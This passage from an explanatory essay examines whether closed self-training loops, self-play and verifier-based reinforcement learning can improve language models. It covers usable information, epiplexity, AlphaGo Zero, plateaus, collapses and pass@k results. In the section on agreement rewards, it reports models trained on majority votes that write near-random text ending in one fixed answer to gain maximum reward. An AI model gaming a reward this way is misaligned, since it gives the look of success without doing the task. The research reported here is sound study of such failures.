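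The inequality does not apply to the small GPT-3 that trained on a larger one's translations, because those translations were a second source of information about French. The larger model had learned more French from its training text than the small one had. For true self-training, Huang, Block and colleagues accept the inequality in their work on sharpening and conclude that any gain must be computational rather than statistical, meaning that the model makes better use of what it already contains.

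### Usable information

That conclusion still leaves a lot of room for improvement, because Shannon's measure ignores how much computation an answer takes. The rules of Go and the position on the board determine the best move. Someone with unlimited computing power could work it out, so in Shannon's terms a person who has read the rules has nothing left to learn about the game. Likewise, the answer to an arithmetic word problem follows from the question, so its uncertainty given the question is zero bits, even for a model that gets it wrong every time.

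Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the limits of the reader into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader can use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, for a reader who has X, is the average loss of the best method in that set:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)].

The usable information is the reduction in loss that X makes possible:

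I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. But a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text.

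Suppose the message in the example reveals which of two equally likely plans an enemy has chosen. The reader can only guess from the encrypted version, so the loss is 1 bit and the usable information is zero. After decryption, the reader picks a plan with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The average loss falls to 0.47 bits, so decryption has created 0.53 bits of usable information.

The set V can also be defined by the type of formula it contains instead of by computing time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the case where V contains only linear formulas. A network's hidden state may then determine a label completely and still contain almost no usable information about it. Gröger and colleagues' linear check on their made-up labelling rules was essentially a test for this linearly usable information.

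For a language model, a natural choice of V is whatever the model can produce in one attempt. Taking 32 samples and choosing the most common answer is then a computation outside V, like decryption, and fine-tuning on the result brings it inside V. This fine-tuning improved PaLM's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K. Each question already implied its correct answer, so there is no gain by Shannon's measure.

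Both measures give the same result for the French nouns. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, the usable information between them is zero for every choice of V. Computation can make information easier to reach only if some is already there.

### When computation leaves something to learn

Even where answers follow from known rules, computing more of them does not always give a model something worth learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the part of a dataset that a limited observer can learn from the part that will always look random to it. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T. Pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

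P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of the program with the smallest total, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second term for P* is the time-bounded entropy, which is the information the observer has to treat as random.

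Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied one of the 256 possible rules 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models soon predicted it perfectly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy.
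- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The models made no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide. The loss fell slowly and kept falling as training continued, which gave high epiplexity and a moderate amount of entropy.

The three programs are almost the same length and ran for the same number of steps. In Shannon's terms, none of them adds information to the first row. But only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The amount there is to learn therefore depends on which computation produced the data, and a developer cannot assume that more synthetic data will contain more to learn.

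Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate of epiplexity, which they call a heuristic, is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. Their more rigorous estimate takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is nearly the same calculation as Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, except that the network starts from random weights.

Both numbers depend on the observer's computing budget. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others worked through the intermediate rows. At small budgets, direct prediction did better, and the models learned more about the moving shapes as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step models found the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply.

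Rearranging data can also change how much a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first makes the data harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the game reached that position, and it gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the board first were better at judging which side was ahead. This result fits the researchers' warning that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task.

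### Self-play in Go

Go was Gwern's main exception to the fourth premise, and AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case. DeepMind (2017) presented the program as a way to do without human knowledge where it is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from the rules alone. A single network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win. It starts with random weights and improves by repeating a cycle:

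1. From the current position, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that did well in earlier simulations, and moves it has rarely tried.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner from there. The program averages this estimate into the value of each move that led to the position.
3. The program chooses its actual move according to how often the simulations visited each option.
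4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner. The next games use the new network.

If π is the search's probabilities, p the network's, and z the result of the game (+1 or −1), training minimises

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights.

The search plays better than the network because it compares positions several moves later, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The simulations show that A loses a group of stones four moves later, so 1,200 of the 1,600 explore B. The search then gives B a probability of 75%, and training moves the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from a better first guess and can use its simulations to look further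 ahead.

In the first games, the Go network's estimates are noise, and the useful signal comes from who won each finished game, which the rules of Go determine without error. A language model voting on its own answers has no equivalent signal, because a vote only compares those answers with one another.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, always playing its top-rated move, reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the earliest AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Training had therefore given the network much of the benefit of search, though there was still a large gap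 that further training could try to close.

Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert players. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to prefer new ones. It had no human games to copy, so it must have worked these sequences out from the rules.

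#### Opponents that teach little

harsimony argued that self-play works because the opponent is neither too weak nor too strong. Against an opponent that moves at random, a learner soon wins every game. Against an unbeatable one, a beginner loses every game. In both cases the learner can predict the result in advance, so the result contains almost no information. A copy of the learner wins about half the time and keeps the results informative as both improve.

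This holds for a learner that sees only who won. Gwern pointed out that a lost game against a superhuman player also contains about 80 excellent moves, one for each of the opponent's turns. If there are around 200 legal moves per turn, each move can carry up to 7.6 bits, so a game can carry up to about 600 bits, compared with at most one bit for the result. A learner that imitates the moves can therefore improve while losing every game. A learner can also benefit from a random opponent if it works out the rules from the moves and then practises against itself.

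### How many bits a checker supplies

A checker's mark works like the result of a game. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the mark supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average is about 0.011 bits. A success would be worth almost 10 bits, but it is rare, and each of the 999 failures is worth about 0.0014 bits because it was expected.

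*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and three related ones to argue that training works best near a 50% success rate. One of the three gives the chance that N attempts at a problem include a mix of successes and failures, which is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. Without that mix, there is nothing to compare. The table gives both quantities, with N = 8 as in the paper's experiments.

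| Success rate per attempt | Average bits per mark | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by changing where attempts began. If only one or two of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, new attempts began partway through a successful one. If six or seven succeeded, new attempts began partway through a failed one, which made the problem harder. On a set of real software bugs, Qwen3-14B matched ordinary training's best score in half the time. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, training took 211 steps without the method, 186 when it adjusted only the hard problems, and 110 when it also adjusted the easy ones, so leaving easy problems unadjusted apparently wastes training too. The method still needs a success to copy from, so it discards any problem on which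 all eight attempts fail.

#### Compared with a worked answer

A teacher's written answer gives the model a signal at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that this signal carries up to 16 bits per token at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At 3 bits per token, a 500-token worked answer would contain 1,500 bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a grade containing at most one bit.

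The gap between being told an answer and having guesses checked is largest for facts that a model cannot work out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's medical catalogue has 18,961 codes, so telling a model the right code for a term gives it about 14 bits at once. If the model has no idea and must guess, its first guess gives it less than a thousandth of a bit, and it needs about 9,500 guesses on average even if it never repeats one. The gap disappears when there are only two options. If the model guesses that a French noun is feminine, being marked right or wrong tells it the gender.

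The marks can still add up over a whole training run. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At one bit per attempt, the marks supply at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, could get that much from about 1.8 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. The model's weights can change by more than the outside information the marks bring in. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model often produces itself. The one-bit limit applies to what the model learns about answers it does not produce.

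*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that marks work despite containing so little information because their few bits are all about succeeding at the task, whereas most of the bits in a text concern incidental choices of wording. As evidence, the essay says that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the supervised training gives a signal at every token. Morris and colleagues made a similar suggestion to explain why supervised fine-tuning needed larger updates.

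That comparison is not a fair test of the essay's claim, because the model wrote those answers itself. The only outside information in them is that they passed the check. At a 50% success rate this is one bit per answer, however long the answer is, and supervised training on successes also ignores the failures. Both methods therefore start from much the same outside information, and the difference may come from how well they use it. A fair test would need answers from a teacher who knows something the model does not.

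The essay's account of the limits is better supported. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model that is a few bits away from success, but it could not teach a model a language from nothing. This is why developers often train a model on examples of a new kind of task first, so that it succeeds often enough for the rewards to be informative.

### A version of the fourth premise that holds

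In the premise, "information" covers facts about the world, consequences of known rules, and the choice of which task to perform. A closed loop has different limits for each.

If a model did not learn a fact about the world in pretraining, such as the gender of a French noun, a medical code or the name of a new employee, it cannot recover that fact by sampling, voting or reasoning. Someone has to supply it through a text, an answer in conversation, or a checker whose grades depend on the fact. Gwern's premise, as he stated it, is true for these cases.

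Good moves in Go, the output of a program and the theorems that follow from a set of axioms are all consequences of known rules, as are the proofs of open problems that AI systems have found. Computation can produce such information when a model lacks it, and training can store the result. Gwern suggested that a code model might learn to imitate a programming environment and then set itself unlimited exercises. But a language model that imagines running a program can get the output wrong and then train on the error, whereas AlphaGo Zero's simulator applied the rules without mistakes. A real interpreter or proof checker removes that risk, but the model is then no longer learning only from its own output. Their feedback contains no facts about the world, only results that the model would have reached itself with enough correct work.

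Choosing a task takes only a few bits in the mixture formula. Agreement among the model's own answers can sometimes supply them, as in majority voting. It could not supply them for the invented reader who liked poems about the sun, because that preference was a fact about a person. Developers often supply some of these bits without noticing. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the models' own unchecked programs without providing solutions, but someone had chosen 10,000 programming problems as the prompts.

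One of Gwern's examples combines all of these. In Go, the player who moves second receives extra points, called komi, and the number differs between rule sets. A program that is not given the komi in advance can practise with both 6.5 and 7.5 until it is superhuman at each. Before the game, it then needs one bit of information about the world, which of the two values applies, to select between the skills it developed by computation.

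The restated fourth premise is therefore that a closed loop adds no facts about the world beyond what the model and its prompts already imply, but can make the model better at using what they imply. This weakens the fifth premise, that the gains come only once. Choosing between existing sub-models ends once the best one leads, but the model can keep working out the consequences of rules for as long as it has the capacity to store them and a reliable way to tell good results from bad.

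## How the gains level off over repeated rounds

According to the fifth premise of Gwern's argument, a closed loop's gains stop once the best sub-model dominates. Researchers have since run such loops for up to 20 rounds. Some scores level off, some keep rising but take more training for each gain, and others rise and then fall. The answers may also become less varied while the score is still rising, which leaves later rounds less to select from. Gwern's argument predicts a plateau but doesn't explain a fall.

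### The gap between judging and generating

A model can improve by selecting among its own answers only if its judgement separates right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well it does so before any training takes place. The model writes many answers, judges each one and keeps those it approves. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them. Let u(y) be 1 if answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(y) be the probability that the model approves it. Then

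gap = Cov(u, v) / E[v],

where Cov is the covariance and E[v] is the average approval rate. The covariance is zero if the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if the model approves everything it writes, and repeated training pushes the model towards that state.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives wrong answers A and B 30% of the time each. When it judges its own answers, it rejects only B. Filtering removes B, so 57% of the kept answers are right (40 out of 70). After training on the kept answers, the model approves everything it writes. The gap is now zero, although 43% of its answers are still wrong.

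The gains last for more rounds when the judge is less decisive. If the model approves A only half the time, accuracy rises from 40% to 73%, then to 84% and 91%. If the judge never changes, the probability of answer y after t rounds is proportional to p₀(y)·v(y)ᵗ. Repeated filtering therefore favours the sub-model whose answers the model approves most often, which may not be the best one.

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model reasoned in writing before it approved or rejected an answer. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for all four. On the 7-billion-parameter model, they also tried a quicker method, keeping the answers for which the model gave the word "Correct" the highest probability. With this method, the gap disappeared after one round. It immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions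 to extremes, like the firm judge in the example, while written judgements slightly improved accuracy on most questions.

Larger models gained more from the loop, but their gains did not continue for more rounds. When Song and colleagues measured the gap relative to the room left for improvement, it grew with pretraining compute across several model families. The smallest models, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no positive gap under almost all methods of judging. Some of the improvement again came from formatting. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put the answer where the marking program looked for it.

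Whether a gap exists depends on the task. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model judging a claimed fact uses the same memory that produced it. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. Smaller models had practically no gap on these puzzles, even though checking a completed grid takes only simple rules.

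A model may still be able to judge its answers usefully when one way of judging them gives a zero gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, two ways of judging gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately, and requiring an answer to pass both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

### Why gains can build up before they fade

harsimony had expected gains to speed up at first, because a better writer gives the filter more good stories to choose from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, develop a similar idea mathematically for loops with a checker. In each round, the model answers n questions, the checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those.

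With unlimited data, one round would be enough, since a model that perfectly imitated its own correct answers would always be right. In practice, training takes more rounds because correct answers are scarce. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets 1,000 training examples from 10,000 questions, and one that succeeds 40% of the time gets 4,000. More examples make a better model, which then produces more examples. This effect weakens at high success rates, where a rise from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth to the training set.

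Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the success rate after each round, given the rate x before it. Apart from a small correction for sampling error, the bound is

F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x.

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and k shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions per round. With γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% is guaranteed 58% after one round, 69% after two, and 71% after three and four. If it starts below about 5%, the guarantee shrinks with each round. Using four times as many questions per round halves k, and the guarantee then levels off at 84% instead of 71%.

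The theorem shows how a loop's gains can speed up and then slow down without any change in the information available, and that the level the loop reaches can depend on how much data each round collects. It does not prove that gains must stop, because the model may do better than the proof can guarantee.

### A plateau that an answer key can break

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a closed loop stops because the model has reached its limit. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. The starting model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer repeatedly. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as right or wrong only if enough of those judgements agreed. They then paired right answers with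 wrong ones and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The model trained on puzzles with two or three people and took tests with up to eight.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% |
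| One round with the answer key | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with the key | 53.2% |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with the key | 52.6% |

The self-judged gains shrink from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. The last gain is doubtful because the figures for the second and third rounds come from the best of several agreement thresholds, and repeated tests vary by about two points. With one of the other thresholds, the third round lowered accuracy to 40.4%. A single round with the answer key then added about ten points, so the plateau came from the model's judgement rather than a limit on what it could learn.

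The outcome also varied with model size. One self-judged round raised the 1-billion-parameter Gemma from 7.8% to only 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter version revised its answers over several turns using its own feedback. After training on the results, it reached 52.8% on these puzzles, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached when it had the answer key.

### Loops that rise and then fall

Models often lose their gains in longer runs. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. In this method, one copy of the model, the questioner, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers to a problem match the most common one, and the solver receives a reward for giving that common answer. At intervals, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to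 each of 500 held-out mathematics problems.

| Round | Accuracy | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and then fell by a third. The solver also found fewer ways to solve each problem, and fewer problems had a correct solution among the eight samples. Premise 5 does not explain this, because if the loop had only put the best sub-model first, accuracy would have stayed at 43%.

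To see the decline coming, Wang and colleagues measured how much new material each round produced. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers of round t − 1 and compared its average loss on the next round's text with its loss on the old text:

Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁).

Cₜ is the learnable information gain. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, Cₜ equals the KL divergence between the two rounds (a measure of how far the new text departs from the old) plus the change in entropy (a measure of variety). In the R-Zero run, Cₜ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

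However, Cₜ can be zero while the model is still changing, as when new text departs from the old by 0.2 units and its entropy falls by 0.2. It also rises with novelty whether or not the new text is correct, so gibberish could score well. Still, it was useful for deciding when to stop. Wang and colleagues followed six methods for 15 rounds, and the accuracy of each rose, levelled off and declined. For every method, Cₜ fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the best checkpoint.

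One of the six methods, STaR, checks its answers against a key, so training on correct answers isn't enough to prevent a decline. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, found that this type of training often does poorly on medical exam questions and can make a model worse over repeated rounds. They saw two causes. The first is that most of the correct answers come from easy questions. Qwen2.5-7B got more than 500 of about 8,300 questions wrong on all ten attempts. The second is that many of the correct answers contained repetitive reasoning. When they deliberately trained a smaller Qwen model on the most repetitive solutions, it wrote longer answers and got fewer right.

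Part of their remedy recovers correct reasoning from failed attempts. If a model generates the right answer partway through an attempt and then abandons it, the method cuts the text where that answer appears and prompts the model for a final answer. This requires the answer key but not a stronger model.

### When agreement becomes the reward

The most dramatic failures occur when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority vote as the reward, much as in TTRL, and compared it with the same model trained with the correct answers. They trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested the models on other competition problems.

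On two of the training sets, training on votes did about as well at its peak as training on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, the two methods improved together at first. After 400 to 600 training steps, the model trained on votes peaked and then deteriorated badly, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. At its peak, the model trained on votes still reached about 75% of the other model's final performance. Training on votes also collapsed in a longer run on one of the other sets.

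As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward, and once every attempt matches, training no longer pushes the model to change.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a voting reward can entrench a wrong answer that the model already favours. The failure here went further, because the answer hardly depended on the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer to quite different problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. The model still had the knowledge to solve the problem, but training had taught it to ignore its own result when giving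 the final answer.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when its score peaks. This uses a few labels to safeguard a much larger amount of unlabelled training. It does not show in advance which tasks are safe for voting, which *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes as an open question.

### Traits that persist without growing

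Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that, despite these collapses, a model trained on its own output usually doesn't drift to an extreme. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, such as flattery, misanthropy or a superstitious faith in luck, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

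In one setting, the models wrote free-form documents and each generation was trained from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next generation only through the documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. Training on chat answers gave similar results. With enough examples, the trait could last for 20 cycles, but it did not grow. The rare exceptions were fragile. One model trained on 24 initial examples about luck became more superstitious with each cycle and, at the extreme, wrote little except emojis. With 26 examples, the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

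DPO amplified traits reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. In every preference pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so every cycle pushed the model further in the same direction. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, amplification mostly disappeared. In the one configuration where it still occurred, the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

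This fits the earlier result that training on unselected samples has no effect on average. A loop needs some selection or comparison to keep changing the model, even if the comparison has nothing to do with quality. But the experiment measured traits, not skills, and a model's mathematics can get better or worse over 20 generations while its level of flattery stays the same.

### Curves for training with a checker

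A checker rejects the wrong answers that a model's own judgement would accept, so RLVR should be able to improve a model for longer. It still slows down. One proposed reason is that the model runs out of variety. The usual measure is the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

averaged over the positions in an answer. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of one.

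*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) discusses a relation that Cui and colleagues reported in 2025. In runs without special measures to preserve entropy, performance R followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

with constants a and b fitted to the run. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, performance rises from 0.43 to 0.54 and then 0.60 as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to zero. The model in effect trades variety for reward, and its ceiling is b − a. On this account, a developer could predict the ceiling early in training, before the model gets near it.

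Later work shows that the trade is not fixed. Reinforcement-learning methods commonly limit, or clip, how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that adjusting those limits is enough to keep entropy from collapsing. But preserving entropy doesn't reliably help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved models by deliberately reducing it.

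*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, had the highest average accuracy for the smaller model, but the larger model's score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every attempt then failed, which left little signal for training to recover from. Low entropy may therefore accompany a plateau in many runs, but it poorly explains the plateau's height.

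#### A ceiling fitted to computing time

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to the amount of computation instead. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the pass rate on new problems of the same kind followed

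R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the fitted values, training with three times C_mid produces 90% of the total gain, and ten times C_mid produces 99%. In the largest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

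A good fit to a curve that levels off doesn't always establish a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only beyond the reach of most training runs. Over the range tested, a straight line against the logarithm of computation fitted just as well. On that line, every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, so each further point takes more computation than the last. The line must eventually stop fitting because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but an unfinished run may not show when. Predictions from both curves were reliable only up to about twice the computation used for fitting, and were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

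#### Does the ceiling belong to the model or the recipe?

Khatri and colleagues found that a ceiling can change even when the model's knowledge does not. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights round numbers slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A researcher who had run only the less precise version might have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of the model's ability.

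Once a recipe is good enough, however, many of its details seem to affect only how quickly it approaches its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time. Most versions ended at a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02.

Other changes did raise the ceiling. Allowing outputs of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and so did larger training batches. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, problems, output length and method. The model's own limit is at least that high and could be higher.

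Loops without a checker can also improve after levelling off if they receive outside information. In the Knights and Knaves experiment, using the answer key raised performance above the plateau. Wang and colleagues added selected outside problems after their own improved loop had levelled off, and the average score over seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. A plateau in a closed loop is therefore strong evidence that the loop has run out of useful signal, but only weak evidence that the model has reached its best possible performance.

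### Models that write their own questions

Two projects bear on whether a model can keep improving with almost no outside data. One is Crescent, which *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. In Crescent, a model writes mathematics questions, removes near-duplicates and answers the rest by majority vote. Training on these questions and answers improved the model's mathematical reasoning and largely preserved its other abilities. Gwern's account allows for this, because agreement between answers can bring out a sub-model no matter who writes the questions. The result would count against the fifth premise only if the model kept improving as it repeated the process.

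Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, did repeat it. People supply only a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra", and each round works as follows:

1. The model writes a question on a topic, together with a worked solution and an answer.
2. It solves the question again from scratch, then solves a paraphrase of it. Sick and colleagues discard the question unless all the answers match.
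3. A copy called the student attempts the question several times. If every attempt gives the expected answer, the question is too easy and they discard it.
4. Another copy, the teacher, sees the worked solution and the answer, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its own attempt towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's, and this averaged model is the one that Sick and colleagues test.

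The teacher uses the worked solution as a hint and does not have to copy it, so mistakes in the solution do less damage. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones, the trained model lost only 1.9 points. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same material lost 5.7 points and ended up worse than before training.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B rose from 37.5% to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven. Its score had slipped to 46.2% after 12 rounds and was still there after 20. The gains continued for more rounds than Song and colleagues saw, but each round used only 285 questions, or about 2,000 over seven rounds. Round counts are hard to compare across experiments because a round in one may involve far more training than a round in another.

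The ceiling again depended heavily on the method. When the teacher copied the student's latest weights instead of averaging them, the model reached only 38.1%. Sick and colleagues compared test scores to choose seven rounds, and they leave the problem of how to decide without labels when to stop to future work.

These scores come from tests in which the model had to answer immediately. The starting model did much better on the same exam when it could reason in writing first, scoring 69.9%, and self-training raised that to 71.1%. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer immediately what it could previously work out in writing. But accuracy with written reasoning also rose on GSM8K, from 72.7% to 80.9%, and none of that increase came from fixing answers that the marking program couldn't read.

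Sick and colleagues conclude that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has. The method's filters test whether the model's answers agree, so a mistake the model makes consistently stays in the training data.

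## What many attempts reveal about the model before training

A closed loop relies only on the model's own judgement. RLVR adds a checker, so it could in principle lead a model to solutions it could not find before. If RLVR only selects, the model should already produce those solutions occasionally before training. Researchers test this by drawing hundreds of answers per problem from the model before and after training and comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) introduced scaling laws for repeated sampling, which describe how this share grows with the number of attempts.

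### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. They used problems from six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and questions about images, where RLVR had started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

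With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Some trained models were almost 30 points ahead with one attempt and still lost the lead. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged the base models, because Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples, and without examples base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

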